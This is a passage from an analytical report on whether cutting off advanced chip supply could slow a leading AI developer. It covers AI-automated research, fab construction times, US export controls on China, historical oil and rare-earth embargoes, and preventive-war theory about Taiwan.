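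That calculation assumes that running the AI researchers takes no chips. They run on the same chips as the experiments. A company with a rising supply can expand both uses together, but in a cutoff each chip running an AI researcher is one fewer for testing its ideas. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of people, but leaves out the chips that experiments need, which it acknowledges could be the bottleneck.

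Only one study has directly tried to measure how well research labor and computing power substitute for each other in AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, compared wages, chip rental prices, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if the inputs substitute well and below 1 if they are complements. One model gave 2.58 and another gave about zero.

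The two results come from the same 27 observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But models also grew, so the price of a single experiment near the size of the largest model rose faster than wages. If progress depends on these experiments, the companies were spending more on them even as their price rose, which looks like they couldn't replace them with researchers. The data aren't enough to tell which of the two economic models is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computing power was a third of training computing power at every company in every year.

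### How much research AI already does

Anthropic claimed in 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude reached at least the next level down, where it does large parts under close direction. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

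Anthropic produced these figures itself, using a method described in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. This is weak evidence on its own because Anthropic's own model graded how much the company uses it. But if the method stayed the same, generous grading alone would be unlikely to produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months.

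The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how fast research goes. When AI speeds up one step, the slower steps take up more of the total time and limit the overall gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Other companies' claims are also self-reported. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's judgment about how far an earlier model, Opus 4.6, could automate research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably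 not by enough to speed up progress much.

### Does the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to turn this evidence into a test. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their data, tripling effective compute raises the score by about 7 points. They also estimate that research effort and software efficiency had each been tripling every year, so tripling efficiency again would take three times the effort.

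Suppose the chips and human staff stay fixed, software efficiency triples this year, and the AI gains 7 points. For efficiency to triple again next year, those 7 points must make the research effort three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Progress accelerates if each point adds more than that, and yearly gains shrink if it adds less.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point on the index. Anthropic staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's 2026 models, made them about four times as productive. The estimate compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 when gains from AI were hard to detect, with a model 16 points higher on the index. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of about twelvefold.

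The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2×, and a twofold gain would imply only about 4% per point. But the gain per point seems to be rising, so an 18-month average may understate the latest gain.

The threshold applies directly to a cutoff because it describes progress without new inputs. The table uses their figures in the harsh version of the delay model, where 9% of chips fail each year. It assumes that research effort falls in proportion to the number of surviving chips.

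| Extra research productivity per ECI point | Software efficiency after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0× | 3.0× | 3.9× | Never (peaks at 3.4×) |
| 9% | 2.3× | 4.0× | 5.8× | Never (peaks at about 7×) |
| 15% | 2.7× | 6.2× | 12× | After about 3.1 years |

At the estimated 9%, AI research roughly doubles the peak but leaves the leader short of a tenfold goal. It helps more with nearby goals, cutting the delay in doubling effective compute from about ten months to seven. At 15%, the leader reaches the tenfold goal about two years late. The model is simple and its inputs are rough, so the differences between the rows matter more than any single number.

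AI may also speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one almost to zero, total efficiency only doubles, and progress then stops until something improves the other. Optimizing code suits AI because the results are easy to check, while new model architectures take longer to verify. AI could also get better at research benchmarks without improving as much at the broader tasks a leader wants it for.

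Experts disagree about how likely highly automated research is. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a workshop the center held in July 2025. Some participants thought the pace of research could rise dramatically, while others saw AI as one more software tool.

### The industrial explosion

The argument for faster rebuilding is that AI could overcome a shortage of workers. Factories can make more machines but not more workers, so building extra factories today soon leaves some without staff. If AI could do human cognitive work, it could at first direct human workers who lack the right skills. Later it could control robots, which could build more robots and factories. The economy would then make its own workforce and growth would compound, a process called the "industrial explosion".

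Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly a fully automated version of the US economy could copy itself. Using the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, he finds that physical output could double roughly once a year. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in under two years. If owners reinvested only half of output, doubling would take about 20 months.

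Binder expects the first doubling to be slower, taking several years, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives a rough historical check. In the most comparable cases, wartime demand sped up the growth of production by 1.4 to 2.2 times. The same boost today would double the output of established robot types every 10 to 16 months.

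For all his figures, Binder assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do human work at a competitive cost. He says current systems aren't close to it. He also assumes no new technology, which makes his estimate conservative in one respect.

His estimate is for the whole economy, though, and a chip supply chain is much less flexible. The tables record how many dollars' worth of machinery an industry buys, but a fab needs particular machines, such as ASML's. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would barely slow growth. But in a cutoff, the leader couldn't buy enough new accelerators at any price. An economy that copies itself grows only as fast as its slowest essential input. The robots would also need ordinary chips for their motors and sensors, many of which now come from Taiwan.

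Binder argues that if a bottleneck like this leaves humans doing one task in 20, output can still grow 20-fold before it needs more people, because workers freed from the other 19 tasks can do the last one. That works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but an accountant whose work is automated can't soon replace an engineer who has spent ten years tuning lithography machines.

### Where the time goes in building a fab

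TSMC's plan for Texas allows four years from the start of construction to the start of operation, and another year to reach full operation. If the machines arrived nine months before production, as at the second Arizona fab, construction would take a little over three years, installation nine months, and the increase to full output one year. The durations in the table that don't come from those plans are rough.

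| Stage | Time | What sets the pace | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | Months to years | Regulators, power companies, local opposition | Draft designs and applications |
| Building and clean rooms | A little over 3 years | Specialist contractors and construction crews | Plan the work; more once robots can build |
| Making the machines | Often a year or more, during construction | ASML and other toolmakers, and their own suppliers | Help suppliers design parts and find faults |
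| Installing and adjusting them | About 9 months | The toolmakers' engineers, test wafers | Diagnose faults, guide less experienced staff |
| Raising yield and output | About 1 year | Time each wafer spends in the fab, engineers' skill | Learn more from each batch |

AI could help soonest in the last two stages, because much of the work there is diagnosis. Engineers look at defects and sensor readings, work out which of several hundred steps caused the problem, and change the settings. An AI system could search this data much faster than a person, but it would still have to wait for wafers. An advanced wafer takes roughly three months to complete the process, so only about four full rounds of trial and correction fit in a year. Engineers already get around this by starting new batches before the old ones finish and by testing short sequences of steps.

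Engineers learn some of the skill by practice and never write it down. AI could recover part of it from the machines' logs. TSMC owns those logs, and the richest ones are in Taiwan, so a leader would need copies in Arizona before a cutoff to get this help.

If AI halved the time for both installation and the increase to full output, the five-year project would still take about 4.1 years. Halving only the construction time would cut it to about 3.4 years, and the leader may not need AI for that. Epoch AI finds that ordinary factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Fabs are harder to build than ordinary factories, and the Texas project follows a commercial schedule rather than an emergency one, but the comparison suggests that permits, labor and urgency account for much of the delay.

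Even if every stage took half as long, the fab would still take two and a half years. If the leader also lost access to ASML, it would have to reproduce a machine that took ASML decades to develop. That step would require the most from AI, and it is the step with the least evidence that AI could succeed.

### Which would help the leader sooner

AI research on existing chips would help sooner than new fabs. If software improves 3× per year, the leader in the delay model reaches a tenfold goal 2.3 years after the cutoff, before new fabs would open even in a two-and-a-half-year rebuild. If software improves only 1.5× per year, the leader needs 7.4 years, and new fabs could help a lot. Under the generous assumption that chip supply returns to its old growth rate as soon as the new fabs open, a five-year rebuild would reduce the delay caused by the cutoff from 5.9 years to about 4, and a two-and-a-half-year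 rebuild would reduce it to about 2.

But in the slow case AI is probably too weak to speed up construction much, and in the fast case the leader doesn't need the fabs to reach its goal. Faster rebuilding would mainly limit the damage to carmakers, phone makers and other industries that need new chips.

The clearest sign that chip threats were losing their power to restrain a leader would be an AI developer whose research computing power stayed flat for a year while its software kept improving as fast as before. Nobody outside the companies can observe that now. As an easier test, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone gave nearly as much as doubling both, a chip shortage would slow progress less than the bottleneck argument implies.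 Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if software is improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, but an ordinary shortage would also raise it.

Outsiders could more easily see evidence that AI was speeding up fabs. If TSMC's third Arizona fab went from the arrival of machines to first production in four or five months instead of nine, even with a newer process and more American staff, something other than experience would probably be helping.

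## What happened when countries were cut off from chips or other critical supplies?

Governments have cut each other off from critical supplies before, and the results help check the delay model, whose inputs are partly guesses. The closest case is China, which has had limited access to the best accelerators since the United States restricted their sale in October 2022. The oil and rare earth cases are less similar but cover a longer period.

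### Four years of American controls

Before October 2022, the United States restricted sales to particular Chinese companies, above all Huawei. The rules it introduced that month covered the whole country. According to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025), they required licenses for certain advanced chips and chipmaking machines, and restricted Americans from helping some Chinese fabs. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a layered strategy in which the United States blocked the chips, then the tools for making them, then the components China would need to build its own tools.

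Washington has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. The table relies mainly on the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) for entries up to August 2025, and on Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) for later ones.

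| Date | American rule | What companies and Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the A100 and H100 | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20; Chinese firms rent better chips in Southeast Asia |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese firms have already stockpiled it |
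| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20 | Smugglers sell over $1 billion of AI chips in about three months |
| July–August 2025 | Allows the H20, for 15% of the proceeds | Beijing restricts H20 imports |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Allows the H200, case by case | Beijing restricts H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Requires licenses to supply chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies | Nvidia stops shipping the H200, without giving a reason |

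By late 2026, both Washington and Beijing were restricting this trade. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so those chips would have added about 30% to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. Beijing was giving up computing power to protect the market for Chinese chips, which suggests that the controls strengthened its commitment to replacing American chips. It may also have been bargaining. The Congressional Research Service suggests that China used its security complaints about the H20 to press for better chips.

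### Stockpiles and leaks

China had time to prepare for most of these rules. Controls take time to draft, which can give buyers advance warning, and temporary licenses may let sales continue after a control takes effect, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2020 China's antitrust regulator had also required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips.

The resulting stockpiles were large. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and its restriction in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that they also stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Epoch expects this memory to run out in 2026, so the stockpile delayed the effect of the memory control by one to two years.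 By contrast, a leader surprised by a blockade would have only the three to six months of chips already on their way to its data centers.

Smuggling supplied more, about 660,000 H100-equivalents according to the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that went missing from legal supply chains and the other on the number and size of sellers in China's gray market. About 160,000 arrived in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, when the H20 restriction increased demand. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the total. The rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected, which nobody knows, so the 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had made a similar estimate for 2024, around 140,000 chips.

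According to trade statistics in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of them to China.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of accelerators after Washington tightened its controls, partly because data centers there could sell computing time to Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule is meant to end this. Under the threshold given in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center's suppliers need a license if it uses more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s to serve Chinese companies. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according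 to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

In the delay model, a holder has to stop more than 86% of deliveries before a stock that had been tripling each year starts to shrink. The American controls stopped far less than that. In 2025, smugglers alone brought in about a quarter of the stock China had at the end of the year, several times what a 9% failure rate would have removed. China's stock of computing power kept growing throughout, but more slowly than the American one.

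### What China could make for itself

Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90% of China's market for AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Huawei is now the main domestic replacement. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million expected from Nvidia.

Even this output depends partly on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. In Epoch AI's breakdown of 2026 production, about 430,000 chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory of this kind, and 80,000 newer ones use smuggled memory. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The other 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. The chips that China could probably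 make with its own memory provide a little over half of Huawei's computing power for the year.

Memory is the tightest constraint on China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, more than twice what TSMC plans for its first Arizona fab. SMIC's best mass-produced process fits half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin, but SMIC could still make far more processors than China has high-bandwidth memory for. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to raise its wafer starts for this memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But Epoch AI estimates that with only domestic high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's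 output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's for running models sooner than for training them. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips in Inner Mongolia for running models rather than training them. Counting each chip as half an H100, that is about 80,000 H100-equivalents. It is also about half the number of those chips that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will make in 2026.

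### How far behind China fell

The largest known Huawei site is at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, where workers began clearing land in October 2023. By August 2026 the data center had about 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If the record for a single site keeps doubling every seven months, Horinger will then have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity.

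China has about a seventh as much total computing power as the United States. If China added only Huawei's 2026 output and 9% of its older chips failed, its total would grow to about 1.35 times its size over the year, while the world's would grow to about 2.6 times its size on the current trend. The American advantage would nearly double, although imports, smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers will make the increase smaller.

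The gap in models has been much smaller. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1 and roughly matched its performance (Egan 2025, *Global Compute and National Security*). Epoch AI compared models released from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that China lagged by about seven months on average. The delay model predicts a longer lag, about 11 months, for a country with a seventh as many chips as the leader, if effective compute grows ninefold per year in both countries.

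China had several advantages that the model leaves out. Its developers could rent foreign chips, which national totals don't count, and concentrate their computing power in a few companies. They could also learn from existing models. Egan notes that many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, possibly by training on o1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Banned hardware may also explain the quality of some leading Chinese models. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in their published weights that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

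Chinese developers still felt the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Weaker demand and lower prices probably explain part of the gap.

### Why a cutoff of the United States would differ

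China's experience probably understates what a sudden cutoff would do to a leader. The controls came in stages, with warnings and exceptions, while a blockade of Taiwan would stop most deliveries at once. Smugglers could get chips into China because factories elsewhere were still making them in huge numbers. If the factories in Taiwan were destroyed, there would be far fewer chips to smuggle. China was also behind another country, so it could copy methods that a leader would have to discover for itself.

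On the other hand, the United States would start with far better chip factories, because SMIC can't buy the best lithography machines. In a Taiwan crisis, the United States would probably still get Korean memory, the part China lacks most, though it would be short of advanced packaging. China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the US economy, according to Epoch AI.

The case is better evidence about substitution than about coercion, because Washington mostly used the controls to slow China down and didn't offer to lift them in return for a specific policy change. China kept its ambitions in chips and has put close to $100 billion into its national chip fund. Some of that effort would have happened anyway, since its plan for an independent chip industry dates from 2014. But before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy worse domestic chips with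 worse software, however much the government wanted them to.

### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands in response to Western support for Israel in its war with Egypt and Syria. Production fell by about 4.4 million barrels a day, roughly 7% of the world's supply, and the price rose from about $3 a barrel to almost $12. Oil companies redirected tankers from other countries to the embargoed countries, so the shortage spread to all importers. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974.

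The oil embargo quickly changed some countries' policies but had little effect on US policy. By the end of November 1973, the European Community and Japan had called on Israel to withdraw from occupied territory, and the oil producers had eased restrictions on most of these countries. The United States kept supporting Israel. It did broker agreements that separated the Israeli army from Egypt's and then Syria's, but these fell far short of the full withdrawal the producers had demanded.

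American net oil imports rose from about 35% of consumption in 1973 to 47% in 1977, then fell to 27% in 1985. Oil from Alaska and a second price shock in 1979 explain much of the fall, so the embargo was not the only cause. France, which had little oil of its own, moved faster. It launched a large nuclear program in 1974, and the nuclear share of its electricity rose from about 8% to 65% by 1985.

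Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in December 1975, but the first oil didn't arrive until July 1977. At the end of 1979, after the Iranian revolution had disrupted supply again, the reserve held about 90 million barrels, enough to replace 11 days of net imports. By the end of 1985 it held almost 500 million barrels, enough for about 115 days. The United States took more than a decade after the embargo to build a reserve that could replace several months of imports, even though oil, unlike accelerators, doesn't become obsolete in storage.

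### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things. China mined about 97% of the world's supply in 2010. That September, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands, and traders reported that Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped. Japan released the captain within weeks of his arrest.

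Rare earths may not have been the reason, because China was also applying other pressure, including detaining four Japanese employees of a construction company. There may not even have been an embargo. China denied it, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later found no uniform fall in imports at Japanese ports. But Japanese companies and officials believed the threat, and that was enough to make them look for alternatives.

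Japan's government set aside about ¥100 billion for new sources of rare earths, recycling and substitutes. In 2011 it helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, whose processing plant in Malaysia began production in 2013. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% by 2018. Prices rose roughly tenfold by 2011, which helped by encouraging manufacturers to use less of the metals, but then collapsed. Molycorp, the company that had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015.

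In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week. In July, according to the Congressional Research Service, Washington lifted its new license requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies. China announced much wider controls in October. Weeks later it suspended them for a year as part of a truce, and Washington reduced tariffs and suspended a rule extending US export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

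The United States therefore changed its policy within about three months, and again in the autumn. It also began paying for substitutes. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which now owns the former Molycorp mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years. The deal's new magnet factory was due to open in 2028, so American manufacturers could expect to keep depending on China for at least three years after the threat.

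### How long substitution takes

| Target and supply | First large substitute | How far dependence fell | Did the target change its policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, oil, 1973 | Reserve began filling after 4 years | Net imports fell from 35% of use to 27% in 12 years | Slightly; Europe and Japan changed more |
| Japan, rare earths, 2010 | Lynas's plant, after about 2.5 years | China's share fell from 90% to 60% in 8 years | It released the captain, for disputed reasons |
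| China, accelerators, 2022 | Huawei's Ascends, in volume after about 3 years | Still uses foreign chips and memory after 4 years | No |
| United States, rare earths, 2025 | Magnet factory, due after 3 years | Too early to tell | Yes, within about 3 months |

A supply threat sped up work on substitutes in all four cases, including Japan's, where the threat may never have been carried out. The first large substitutes took two to four years, and in the two older cases dependence took eight to twelve years to fall substantially. Four cases can't show a general rate, and higher prices and existing plans drove part of the change in each. But the time to a first substitute is consistent with how long fabs and packaging plants take to build, and TSMC was already moving some production abroad before anyone threatened the leader over AI.

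Governments that conceded quickly gave up little. A government gives up far less by releasing a captain or restoring sales of design software than by abandoning an ally or an AI program, so V in the expected-cost rule was small. These cases suggest that a credible chip threat could quickly win a limited concession, but they give little reason to think it could make a leader stop developing AI.

After a crisis passes, countries may do less to replace a supply if it is cheap again. American net oil imports rose again, reaching 60% of consumption by 2005, and the American rare-earth miner Molycorp failed when rare-earth prices fell. A supplier that ends a cutoff and sells cheaply again may therefore keep some of its leverage, unless the target subsidizes substitutes that can't compete on price. The Pentagon's price guarantee for MP Materials, another rare-earth miner, is meant to do this.

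## Does a closing window push states to act early?

Buyers who lost supplies of oil in 1973 and rare earths in 2010 reduced their dependence over the following eight to twelve years. A state that can threaten chip supply can foresee a similar decline in its target's dependence. If its threat will be much weaker in a few years, it may do better to carry it out now, even at serious harm to itself, than to wait and bargain with less leverage.

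Political scientists call this the problem of preventive war. The standard account is James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They hide their strength and bluff about their resolve, or they can't commit to a deal because no court or police force above them will enforce it.

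The second reason matters most here. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be generous later, but by then it will have the power and the incentive to ask for more. In Fearon's account, the weakening state fights because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime once its rival has pulled ahead. This can happen even if the weakening state doesn't expect an attack and neither side misjudges the other.

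### A deal both sides want and can't make

Suppose a stake is worth $100 billion a year for ten years. The holder can extract $50 billion in the first year, while the leader badly needs new chips, but only $10 billion a year after that. If the holder waits and bargains each year, it gets $140 billion in total.

The holder could instead carry out the cutoff now. Suppose this sets the leader back enough to give the holder 30 a year for the whole decade, and that each side takes a one-time loss of 100. The holder then gets a net 200 over the decade.

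| What happens | Holder's total | Leader's total |
|---|---|---|
| They bargain each year | 140 | 860 |
| The leader gives up everything in year one, then they bargain | 190 | 810 |
| The holder acts now | 200 | 600 |
| The leader pays 25 a year under a binding deal | 250 | 750 |

The leader would like to buy the holder off, but the most it can hand over in the first year is the whole 100. After that the holder gets only 10 a year, for a total of 190, which is too little to stop it from acting. A fixed payment of 25 a year would be much better for both, and any fixed payment between 20 and 40 a year would leave both better off than a fight. But the holder can't rely on such a promise, because the leader could cut the payment to 10 from the second year and the holder would have no good way to punish it.

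Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general test for this kind of breakdown. Let B be everything there is to divide, and let M be the amount that a side can secure on its own. Ignoring interest, bargaining fails if

M(leader, next year) − M(leader, now) > B − [M(leader, now) + M(holder, now)]

The left side is the shift in power. In the example, the leader can secure 600 now and 810 from next year, so the shift is 210. The right side is what the two would save by not fighting, 1,000 − 800 = 200. The shift is larger than the saving, so the holder acts.

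That margin is small, and it depends on valuing money in year ten as much as money in year one. If the holder discounts the future by 5% a year, acting is worth about 143 to it today and the leader's best first-year offer is worth about 171, so the holder would take the offer. It would still act if the leader offered only the 50 that the leader has to pay anyway, since that path is worth about 121.

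The speed of the decline matters too. If the holder could extract 50, 40, 30 and 20 in the first four years and 10 a year after that, waiting would yield 200, as much as acting, and a small extra payment would keep the peace. A fading threat therefore gives the holder a reason to act only if the decline is steep compared with the cost of acting.

### Would leverage over chips fall that steeply?

In the delay model, a closing window could push states to act early. If a leader needs ten times its current effective compute, and its chips and software each improve threefold a year, a cutoff today would delay it by 1.2 years, but a cutoff a year from now would delay it by only about three weeks. For a leader that needs 100 times its current effective compute, the delay would fall more slowly, from 2.5 years to 1.3. If that leader's dependence on AI were also growing quickly, the total loss from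 a cutoff could rise for a year or so before falling, and the holder would gain by waiting.

New fabs would reduce the holder's leverage more gradually, because demand for accelerators is growing too. The opening of packaging plants in Arizona could reduce it more sharply.

The fall would therefore be steepest if the leader were close to its goal. Outsiders can't measure how close it is, so a holder would have to rely on claims by AI companies and politicians.

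The example also assumes that the benefits of acting last for ten years. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories of this type don't adequately explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection seems especially strong for a cutoff, because the leader survives and rebuilds. If the holder's 30 a year lasted only as long as the leader's delay, acting would beat waiting only if the delay exceeded eight years (30 × 8 − 100 = 140). For a tenfold goal, the delay model gives less than six years even with slow software progress. The payoffs are invented, so eight years isn't a real-world estimate. But a holder that can only postpone the leader's rise has much less reason to act than one that can use the pause to overtake it.

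### China and Taiwan's fabs

China is the state most likely to hope for that. In an article on the law and security site Lawfare, *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) argue that China faces a "shrinking window of opportunity". Taiwan's chip industry, its "silicon shield", protected the island partly because an attack would disrupt supply chains that China relied on too. American export controls have weakened that restraint by cutting China off from the best Taiwanese-made chips, while American AI companies depend on those chips more than ever.

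If Chinese leaders came to believe that AI was about to give the United States an insurmountable lead, an attack on Taiwan could serve both to unify it with China and to stop the flow of chips. Stopping the chips will bring less benefit as TSMC's foreign plants become able to operate independently, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick don't expect to any meaningful degree before 2030. They also think China's economic leverage, which it has used through controls on rare earths and magnets, may weaken over time.

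They also point to political dates. Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, his last party congress as leader may come late that year, and both the United States and Taiwan elect presidents in 2028. The order does not mean that Xi has decided to invade, and they don't claim it does.

They add substantial caveats. They expect politics to dominate any decision about Taiwan, because the Communist Party has staked its legitimacy on unification. China's economy is fragile, and corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about its military. It's also unclear whether Xi thinks artificial general intelligence is near. Beijing may regard such predictions as hype and focus on applications like robotics.

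Beijing's restrictions on imports of Nvidia's H200 support that last point. A government that expected AI to settle the balance of power within a year or two would probably have taken the chips. This evidence is only suggestive, because Beijing may have had other reasons for refusing them. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also think that rapid progress in American labs and heated rhetoric in Washington might lead Beijing to change its mind.

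A second reply is that China would be destroying its own chip supply. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* points out that until recent years TSMC made nearly all of China's computing power as well as America's. China still uses foreign accelerators made in Taiwan, and its factories need Taiwanese chips for many other products. Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade to hurt China nearly three times as much as the United States, relative to the size of each economy. This reply weakens slowly as Huawei's output grows, but even if China made all its own accelerators, losing the ordinary chips used in phones and cars would still be a large loss.

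China's economic trouble could make its leaders more cautious or more rash. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick list it as a reason for caution. The American Interest's *Danger* (2018), an article on falling powers, describes a path to war in which a country rises, peaks and begins to decline before it has achieved its ambitions. Its leaders can become rash because they can no longer deliver what they promised. If that is right, a weak economy would add to the pressure that a closing window puts on China to act early.

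In Fearon's account of 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power and accepted a serious risk of war, though at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that this preventive motive didn't cause the war alone but made Berlin much more willing to risk one. By analogy, concern about AI seems more likely to make Beijing take more risks in a crisis that began over something else than to make it launch an invasion it would otherwise never attempt. For example, Beijing might maintain a blockade that it would otherwise have lifted.

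The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops artificial superintelligence. This claim doesn't depend on chips. The post calls such a war pre-emptive, but in Fearon's terms it would mostly be preventive, driven by fear of a later shift in power rather than by the advantage of striking first.

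### Windows that leaders imagine

In *Military Power and the Causes of War* (2018), lecture notes for his MIT course, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that a closing window is dangerous even before anyone decides to fight. A declining state becomes more willing to risk a war it doesn't want, because war now looks better than war later. It also discounts the rising state's promises. Because it hurries, negotiations end before they can produce an agreement, and there is too little time to give a clear warning, so the other side underestimates the declining state's resolve. Van Evera cites Finland, which misread the Soviet Union's will in 1939.

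He also thinks that real windows are rare, though leaders often believe they face one. He quotes the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck's view that preventive war usually amounts to committing "suicide from fear of death". The point applies to chips because estimates of a cutoff's effects depend on so many uncertain inputs. Two competent analysts could differ by years on how long a cutoff would delay the United States, and a leader under pressure might settle on the estimate with the least time left to act.

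Japan's 1941 attack on the United States, which Van Evera lists as a preventive war, is an uncomfortable precedent because an embargo helped cause it. In July the United States cut off Japan's oil, leaving it with reserves for about two years at most. American shipyards were also about to build a far larger navy than Japan's. Japanese leaders gave themselves weeks to choose between a settlement and war, and in December they attacked a country with many times their industrial capacity.

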